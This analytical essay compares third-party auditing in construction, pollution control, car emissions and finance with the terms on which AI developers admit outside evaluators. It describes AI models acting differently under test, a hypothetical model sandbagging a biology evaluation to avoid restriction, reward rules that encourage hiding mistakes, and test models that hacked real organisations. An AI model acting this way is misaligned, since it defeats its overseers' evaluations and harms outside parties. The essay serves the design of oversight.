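Suppose a contractor does 100 jobs and 20 are faulty. A strict inspector finds 16 of those and a weak one finds 4. Now suppose the contractor learns how weak the inspection is and gets careless, so that 30 jobs are faulty. If the weak inspector still finds one in five, he records only 6.

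| Inspection | Faulty jobs | Faults recorded | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Weak, before the contractor reacts | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Weak, after the contractor gets careless | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The number of faulty jobs has risen by half, but the number on record has fallen from 16 to 6. Someone who read only the records would conclude that the contractor had improved a great deal, and might recommend weaker inspection elsewhere.

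Boeing's record, by contrast, worsened after the door plug accident in January 2024. The FAA spent six weeks examining production of the 737 MAX, and *The New York Times* reported in March that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks and Spirit 7 of 13. The FAA had inspected more closely than before, and the factories had probably not become much worse in January.

Misreading the records can also change how people behave. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) studied audits of government purchasing in Chile. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as similar contracts awarded directly to a supplier, and auditors detected twice as many infractions in them. The audits made officials less likely to hold auctions, even though auctions are more transparent. If AI developers face similar incentives, those with the fullest logs could look the worst and respond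 by recording less.

Someone else can correct for this by measuring a random sample of the work again, without seeing the first inspector's results and preferably without warning. If 30 of 100 jobs are faulty, a careful team that checks a random 20 of the 100 will find about 6 faulty ones. Scaled up to all 100 jobs, that suggests a total of around 30, compared with the 6 on record.

A sample that small is imprecise, and the team might easily find as few as 3 faulty jobs or as many as 9. But even 3 would suggest that about 15 of the 100 jobs were faulty, more than twice the number in the records. Olken's engineers measured work this way when they dug up the roads, as did researchers in Gujarat who used back-checks to test pollution auditors.

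The second team has to measure the work itself, because if it only rereads the first inspector's paperwork, it will repeat the same omissions. It also has to arrive while the work can still be measured. Once a floor is poured or a cabin wall is closed, measuring may require drilling.

### How far an AI developer resembles a contractor

Much of an AI developer's work is also hard to see in the finished product. During training, staff decide which data to include, which behaviour to reward and which warning signs to ignore. These choices affect how the model behaves, but nobody can reliably infer them from the finished weights. For example, if the training data included the questions from a safety test, the model may score well without being any safer, and an outsider who sees only the score can't easily tell.

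So the best time to inspect is often before or during a training run. An auditor could look at the list of data sources and the reward rules, and make sure the developer keeps logs and intermediate checkpoints. An auditor who arrives just before release is more like an FAA inspector in a finished cabin. Apollo uses the same reasoning to argue against testing only the final checkpoint.

The Brazilian results suggest that audits of AI developers would work best where auditors can check records. A developer can't easily dispute a finding that a large training run appears in its computing records but not in its disclosures. An auditor's opinion that staff didn't take a risk seriously enough is harder to prove, like a patient's claim that a clinic was closed. If developers had to document important training decisions, as Brazilian officials must document purchases, auditors could prove some of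 those judgements.

In some ways AI is easier to inspect than a building. If the developer keeps its checkpoints and logs, outside auditors can test an old version repeatedly without damaging anything, while an engineer has to break the floor to see the steel. But digital records are easy to delete, and a model, unlike concrete, may behave differently when it appears to be under test.

The biggest difference between builders and AI developers is who writes the specification. A builder works from drawings that the client has approved, so an inspector can count the reinforcing bars and compare the number with the drawing. An AI developer often writes its own safety framework, so it can lower a requirement instead of breaking it, and better inspection alone can't prevent that.

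AI developers also usually have no single client with a right to inspect the work before it can no longer be seen. A property owner can refuse to pay a builder who won't wait for the inspector, but an AI company's customers mostly arrive after training is over, and the people a dangerous model might harm may not be customers at all.

### When the outside test is the faulty work

Outside firms that developers hire to test their models are contractors, and they can make mistakes too. Tests of hacking ability are especially risky because the tester has to let the model attack something. The targets should be imitations on a sealed network. If someone sets up the network wrongly, the model may attack a real company, and the results may look much like those of a successful test.

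In 2026, misconfigured outside tests let models reach real companies in cases involving Meta and Google. The testing firm Irregular had a part in both. These cases were separate from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) named two of the models as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5; the third was an internal model. Mythos 5 had put a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

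The tests in Anthropic's July disclosure dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one at least three months later, though the company may have noticed sooner. A June count of publicly known incidents would have left out all three and made the testing look safer than it was.

As in the building trade, inspection could begin before the work starts. Before anyone puts a model on the test network, someone other than the tester could try to reach the internet from inside it. This check is quick and doesn't require understanding the model. After the tests, a second team could read a random sample of the network logs, including those from tests that everyone thought had gone well.

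An audit that covers only the developer's own staff and systems could miss faults in the work of outside testers. The audit would need to include them, just as the FAA's oversight of Boeing had to include a Kansas factory that another company owned at the time. That could be awkward for auditors who also run tests, because someone else would have to check their work.

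## Whether auditors report truthfully when the audited firm pays them

An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client to a more lenient rival, so there is reason to expect biased reports. Proving bias, however, requires someone to repeat the auditor's measurements and compare the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such a comparison in Gujarat, the Indian state where doubling the government's own inspections had little effect.

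### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's pollution regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought government inspections were failing, ordered plants that could pollute heavily to get a private audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

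The court saw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, the regulator recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report. Most AI auditors today work under looser rules.

The regulator thought the audit reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Plant owners went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the regulator never acted on the results.

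The low price of audits was another warning sign. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (roughly $200). Most plants in the study made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees for the visits, samples and laboratory work. An auditor who did this work at the average price would have lost 16,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. If a client only wants a favourable report, an auditor can win business by skipping the work and charging less.

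### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 plants chosen at random stayed in the old system, while the other 233 had audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for an honest audit and a small profit.
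- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how much they varied. For example, if an auditor reported 140 units of a pollutant, the back-check found 200, and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be (140 − 200) / 100 = −0.6. A perfect match would score zero. They averaged each auditor's scores across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors then received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

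Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants in the old system. The auditors there had no warning, so the results show what they did when they expected no back-checks.

### How often the auditors misreported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the back-checks 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

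A result just under the limit attracts less suspicion than a very low one. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because making up a passing figure was cheaper than measuring the smoke. The old audits were therefore of little use even for identifying the cleanest plants.

Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%.

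These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors disclosed. Under the old system, 44.3% of back-check readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only 15.5% of readings as over it. Even if every reported violation was real, they disclosed only about 35% of violations. Under the reform, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, which raises the share to about 86% on the same assumption.

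In the hypothetical example above, a client's influence cut an auditor's reporting rate from 80% to 20%. The gap in Gujarat was nearly as large, although some of it came from auditors who hadn't taken the measurements.

The reform didn't end misreporting. Auditors under the new rules still reported smoke-particle readings just below the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

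### The same auditors under different rules

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. If the reform had merely attracted more honest firms, each firm would have reported in much the same way wherever it worked. Instead, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. (A smaller comparison of these firms' readings with the back-checks pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant.)

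The comparison suggests that the terms of the job mattered more than the auditors' character. It also makes it unlikely that extra money alone improved the audits, since a firm could have spent that money on better work at any plant. All of these firms already had the regulator's approval, so a register of AI auditors, like the one California is setting up, could keep out unqualified firms but might not make the others honest.

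### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

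The dirtiest plants probably improved most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties once audits became more truthful. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when its reading was more than ten times the limit.

The experiment is good evidence that honest private audits can help where more government inspection doesn't, but the auditors still relied on the government to punish the violations they found. Honest AI audits might achieve much less if they went to a regulator that couldn't act on them.

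Duflo and her colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. In each year about 30% of plants in the reformed system filed no audit report, so even truthful auditing left many plants uncovered.

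### Which part of the reform worked

This trial can't show the effect of paying auditors from a common fund alone, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package of changes and there were too few plants to test each change separately. Some supporters of supervised auditing still cite it as evidence for common-fund payment.

Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers didn't introduce it at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the old system became more accurate after one of their clients had a back-check.

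The higher fee probably wasn't enough on its own to make auditors report truthfully. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, so the average auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

Duflo and her colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets, unless back-checks make a false report risky. With back-checks alone, clients would still prefer lenient auditors. An auditor can't afford to take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

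### Car inspections in New York

New York State's car inspections help test this argument, because the state fixes the price and inspects the testing stations but lets drivers choose where to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Most stations also repair cars, so a satisfied customer can be worth far more than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

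Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. In the simplest comparison, each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that with one extra competitor nearby, a station passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers allowed for each car's age, model and mileage.

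This wasn't a randomised experiment, and stations in busy areas could differ in other ways. But several details point to competition for customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.
- Competition raised the pass rate for older cars, whose tests were easier to cheat, but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- It also had almost no effect on the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

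State officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the stations in 2010. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But with about seven million tests a year, that was only one audit per 1,000 tests, while back-checks in Gujarat covered one reading in five. New York's experience suggests that a fixed price and light supervision won't stop leniency while customers can shop around, but it doesn't show whether much more frequent checks would.

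Bennett and colleagues also cite research finding that bond ratings became more generous after a third rating agency entered the market. Having many more AI auditors would ease the shortage of experts, but if developers choose their own auditors, it would also make it easier to find a lenient one.

### Supplier factories

Big brands often have auditors check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had visited the supplier before, or had less experience or training.

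The size and range of the sample make this useful support for the Gujarat result. But the payer was not randomly assigned, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed from the rest in other ways. The study also had no equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks to show how many violations each factory really had.

The findings on training and repeat visits suggest that changing who pays auditors wouldn't fix everything. A poorly trained auditor can miss a fault without wanting to please the client. A team that knows a factory well may also be too comfortable there, whoever pays. Critics have the same worry about embedded evaluators.

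Clients can also influence the written report. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. A brand might then learn about a danger that workers and regulators never hear about. Human Rights Watch also cites a study of a supplier that made goods for 70 brands. In nearly half the cases, the brand required the factory to pay the auditors.

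### Inspecting the auditors

Listed companies pay their own auditors, so financial audits can show whether supervision improves audits without changing who pays. The US board that oversees these auditors, the PCAOB, must inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the US securities regulator, including firms abroad. Some foreign governments don't let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors the board could inspect did higher-quality audits than those it couldn't.

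This suggests that supervision can improve audits even when the client keeps paying. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the study used indirect measures of quality, and countries that admit American inspectors may differ from those that refuse.

*Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* deals with part of that problem by using differences in when governments began to allow inspections. Foreign companies whose auditors came under inspection could raise money more cheaply than those whose auditors didn't. That alone wouldn't prove that the audits were better, because investors may simply have felt reassured. But analysts' forecasts also improved, which suggests that the companies' accounts had become more informative.

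Reputation may also encourage auditors to report truthfully. Duflo and colleagues found some signs, even in Gujarat, that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also think auditors have more reason to protect their reputation in a market with only a few firms, as in AI. But they note that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without public oversight.

### Volkswagen

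Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows that independent testers can also be wrong if they use a test the company has learned to beat. American regulators repeated manufacturers' approval tests for about 15% of vehicles, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015). Repeating a test is a good way to catch a manufacturer that invents its results, but Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test.

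Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The car kept its emissions low during those tests but polluted far more on the road.

The ICCT, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal driving. They fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them around California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both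 as Volkswagens. The third car mostly met the standard but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, tested the two Volkswagens in its own laboratory, and both passed comfortably. The engineers found the excess pollution because they measured the cars on the road, under conditions that the software didn't detect as a test. Volkswagen wasn't paying CARB for a favourable result, so a lack of independence doesn't explain why the laboratory missed the pollution.

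The university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), said that the university received about $69,000 for the project and that "serendipity played a major role". Cheap outside research can find a huge fault that officials have missed for years. But no one had a duty to do this research, and the cheating might have lasted longer if the ICCT hadn't been curious about diesel cars.

The engineers had tested only three cars, and Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles. Regulators had to investigate further to find the software. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

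By then it was September 2015, more than a year after the engineers' report. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists affected cars going back to the 2009 model year. Outsiders spotted the discrepancy, and regulators had the power to make the company explain it. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software in future.

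### Which remedies would work for AI

The Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on standard safety tests. AI models can also behave differently under test, so a second auditor who runs the same test could get the same misleading result. Auditors also need to look at records of ordinary use and run tests that resemble it. Outsiders can do some of this without asking the developer if the model is public, much as the engineers could drive a car that was already on sale, but not if only the company's staff use the model.

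A central fund would be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy. Frontier developers could pay a compulsory fee, as nuclear plant owners do, and a public body could pay the auditors. The fee would have to cover the cost of the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit costs $300,000 or more, so a developer that paid $50,000 for a supposedly thorough audit would deserve the same suspicion as a Gujarat plant that paid 10,000 rupees.

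Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and her colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A regulator could choose an AI developer's auditor for several years at a time, which would at least stop the developer from replacing an auditor that criticised it.

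Back-checks would work well for anything a second team can measure again. If the developer keeps the model version, prompts and scoring rules, another auditor can rerun a safety test at modest cost. The second auditor can also recount a random sample of alerts in the monitoring logs or check who has access to the model weights.

A judgement about a training run is much harder to repeat. Suppose an auditor concludes that the developer's reward rules didn't encourage a model to hide its mistakes. To check this, a second team might need months of access to the same confidential records and staff. Some of the evidence may no longer exist, and retraining the model would cost far more than the audit. Two honest experts could also disagree, so a different answer wouldn't prove the first auditor lied.

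Back-checks also deter dishonesty better when an auditor makes many separate measurements. If an auditor invents readings on ten visits and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one false visit gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If an auditor of an AI developer slants one crucial judgement, the chance is only 20%. In Gujarat, the researchers could also average out honest errors over many readings, which is impossible with a single opinion.

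Supervisors could still check how the auditor reached that opinion by asking which logs it read, whom it interviewed and which findings it removed from earlier drafts. This would expose an auditor who hadn't done the work or had dropped a serious finding at the client's request. It would be less useful against one who looked at everything and reached a conclusion that suited the client.

Another option is for a supervisor to secretly plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal. In AI, a regulator could arrange for a few false entries in a copy of the developer's logs, then check whether the auditor reports them. This would test the auditor without a second full audit. However, someone at the developer would probably have to help and could tip off the auditor, and a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one.

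Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest remedy to transfer to AI audits, because it requires a reliable way to tell who was right. It could work for test scores and incident counts. For broader judgements, a bonus for agreeing with a second team would encourage both teams to give the conventional answer, and a bonus for each fault found would encourage auditors to report trivial ones.

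## The terms on which auditors work inside AI companies

Frontier AI developers choose their own assessors. Polluting plants in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, who wrongly passed many of them. Unlike those auditors, some AI assessors refuse to take money from the companies they examine. But a company can still influence an assessor without paying it, by deciding which models it may test, which staff it may question and what it may publish. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in late 2026 differ on these terms, sometimes even between two assessors at the same company.

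### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei promised to let outsiders in. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would watch models in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. They would also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

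Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so it wasn't clear in September whether Accenture could publish a finding that Anthropic wanted to withhold.

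Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two firms set up a joint business group, and Anthropic said the group's first product would help companies put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the centre of their software development. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, the partners planned to train 30,000 people on Claude, and in March 2026 Accenture launched a security product that runs on it. Accenture has projected that its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in a year.

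A damning report on Claude could therefore lose Accenture the evaluation contract, and it might also put off customers who buy Accenture's Claude-based services. This gives Accenture a good reason not to look too hard for faults. Enron's auditor had a similar conflict of interest, since it also earned consulting fees from Enron. There's no evidence that Accenture has softened a finding, and its knowledge of how businesses use AI could help it notice faults that a research group would miss.

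A second evaluator without these ties would be a useful safeguard. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. METR began work inside Anthropic in October, using its own funding. It has close to an employee's access, apart from the exclusions described earlier, and can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions.

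### Money and other ties

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and that it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

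Accenture would almost certainly fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also connects the letter to the joint business group.

The letter doesn't stop a developer from paying an evaluator a flat fee. Its protection is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator that hopes for a second contract has the same reason to please the client as Gujarat's auditors had.

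METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. CNBC (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. It was also unpaid for assessing whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Some critics still doubt its independence. One, the former White House adviser David Sacks, points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

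Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from developers and their employees, even for evaluations, but requires it to disclose that funding. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing directly from the companies. When it last updated the policy, it had never carried out a paid evaluation.

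More than a third of Transluce's income came from donations by people who work at two companies it might criticise, and who may own shares in them. The donors could also prefer that Transluce be tougher on one company than on the other. The donations don't give either company control over Transluce's reports. Transluce publishes the figures, so readers can at least take them into account.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor who wrote an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A non-profit that refuses a developer's money has a similar worry. It still isn't fully independent of the developer, because it can't do its work if the developer refuses to let it back in.

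### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI announced in November provide much less access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries out tasks and the developer rewards the behaviour it wants.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms, which let METR sample checkpoints, transcripts of what the model did, and monitoring records from the run. METR can choose what to investigate within those limits, but faults in any other training run are out of scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. A second METR assessment,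 of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing what it would cover.

Apollo can examine relevant code and data, query intermediate checkpoints, and read the model's reasoning and the rewards it received during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's access covers only certain claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

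Transluce can use a handful of models for six weeks, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. It can also review some of OpenAI's tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce or its staff, but it covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That is one of the best terms in any of the four agreements, because a company usually faces no consequences for refusing access if the refusal isn't made public.

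Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. As thezvi remarks, this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but an outsider who helps a company build a model is poorly placed to audit it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

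None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was one of the main tasks Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Its plans with Transluce give that expectation some support. The two organisations intend to hold a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

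In the table below, the developer chose the assessor in every case. It is less clear who pays Apollo and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Who pays | What it may see | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to what an employee sees | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Close to what an employee sees, with exclusions | Anthropic, but METR can dispute it publicly | METR |
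| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Code, data, checkpoints and reasoning relevant to agreed claims | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo, in two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | METR | Samples from one large training run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions | Transluce, but only on released models |
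| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models in training | Unclear | Goodfire, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Who may talk to the assessors

OpenAI also has a say in whom the assessors meet, and it must approve each Transluce employee who works on site. It can screen these employees for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since a careless or dishonest visitor could leak secrets to a rival, but the company could also use it to keep out a critic it finds troublesome.

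Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. It can suggest names, but if anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wants to report a problem without OpenAI knowing who raised it therefore has little reason to come forward. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, inspectors can talk to any worker in private.

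Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that staff had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need either the logs or OpenAI's confirmation. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it relies on OpenAI to confirm facts that may embarrass it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so OpenAI can't hide the matter completely.

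OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, while it was still finalising these agreements. According to thezvi, all three were safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told CNBC that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

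Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and the two accounts don't fully contradict each other. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission may be both helping the evaluation and breaking a confidentiality rule. Everyone involved also has an interest in how the dismissals are perceived. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals probably made other staff more cautious about talking to assessors, who depend on such conversations to learn where to look.

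A written rule on what staff may tell an assessor would help both sides. Legal protection for staff who speak to assessors is patchy. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but it doesn't mention private assessors. An employee who told an assessor such as Apollo instead of the attorney general might therefore have less protection.

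### Access levels

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access to a model but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a way to fill that gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider how much of the model evaluators can use, how much information they receive about it and how long they have. They then define three Access Levels, which describe an evaluator's access to a model. (The similarly named AI Assurance Levels rate how much confidence a whole audit can justify.)

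- **AL1:** The evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, and knows little else about it. This is "black-box" access.
- **AL2:** The evaluator has a partial view of how the model works and substantial information about it, which is "grey-box" access.
- **AL3:** The evaluator can study the model's full inner workings, including its weights, and has comprehensive information. This is "white-box" access.

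The level matters because a model could fail a test on purpose. Suppose a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen but has learned that high scores on biology tests lead developers to restrict it, so it deliberately gets 70 of 100 questions wrong. An evaluator at AL1 sees a score of 30% and may reasonably conclude that the model knows little biology.

If access at AL2 includes the model's raw reasoning, the evaluator might see the model work out the right answer and then decide to give a different one. The evaluator would then know not to trust the 30% score.

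The model might also fail on purpose without mentioning it in its reasoning. At AL3, the evaluator could train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and test it on new questions. If its score jumped from 30% to 90%, it probably had most of the knowledge already. An evaluator at AL2 who could only read the reasoning would miss this.

More access also makes the weights easier to steal, so a developer might reasonably insist that evaluators at AL3 work on its premises and equipment. The risk of theft is a reason for careful security, but not for restricting every evaluator to AL1.

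Apollo and Transluce seem closest to AL2 at OpenAI, since both can read reasoning that ordinary users don't see. Goodfire's study of the models' inner workings is closer to AL3. Of the three, Goodfire perhaps has the deepest view of the models, and it is the one that reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Access Levels describe only access to the model, so an agreement to audit the whole company would also have to cover its records and staff.

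### Redacting secrets and redacting bad news

A developer has good reasons to remove some details from a public report. Instructions for bypassing a safeguard could help criminals, and a description of a training method could help a competitor. The terms of an audit can let the developer remove those details without letting it remove the auditor's conclusion.

If Apollo found that OpenAI's reward rules had encouraged a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI might want to keep the exact rules secret. The published report could still say that the rules encouraged concealment, that OpenAI redacted the rules' wording, and that readers therefore can't check Apollo's reasoning. If the report said only that Apollo had studied the reward rules, OpenAI would have redacted the unfavorable finding as well as the rules.

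Apollo's agreement explicitly allows OpenAI to ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Someone still has to judge whether confidentiality is OpenAI's real reason for a request, and almost any unfavourable finding about a secret system will include some confidential information. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction therefore protects readers better than OpenAI's promise not to remove findings for being unfavourable.

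METR and Redwood Research didn't have that right in an earlier examination of OpenAI's monitoring system, in July and August. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. Reuters reported that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the two groups couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They still published serious weaknesses, but readers couldn't tell what was missing. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

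Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Opus 5.5, and that METR approved the final text. METR could therefore reject a false statement. But the company can still influence a report by suggesting milder wording, and readers can't see those changes as they could a redaction. A company can correct factual errors just as well by sending comments, which the evaluator could then publish along with its replies.

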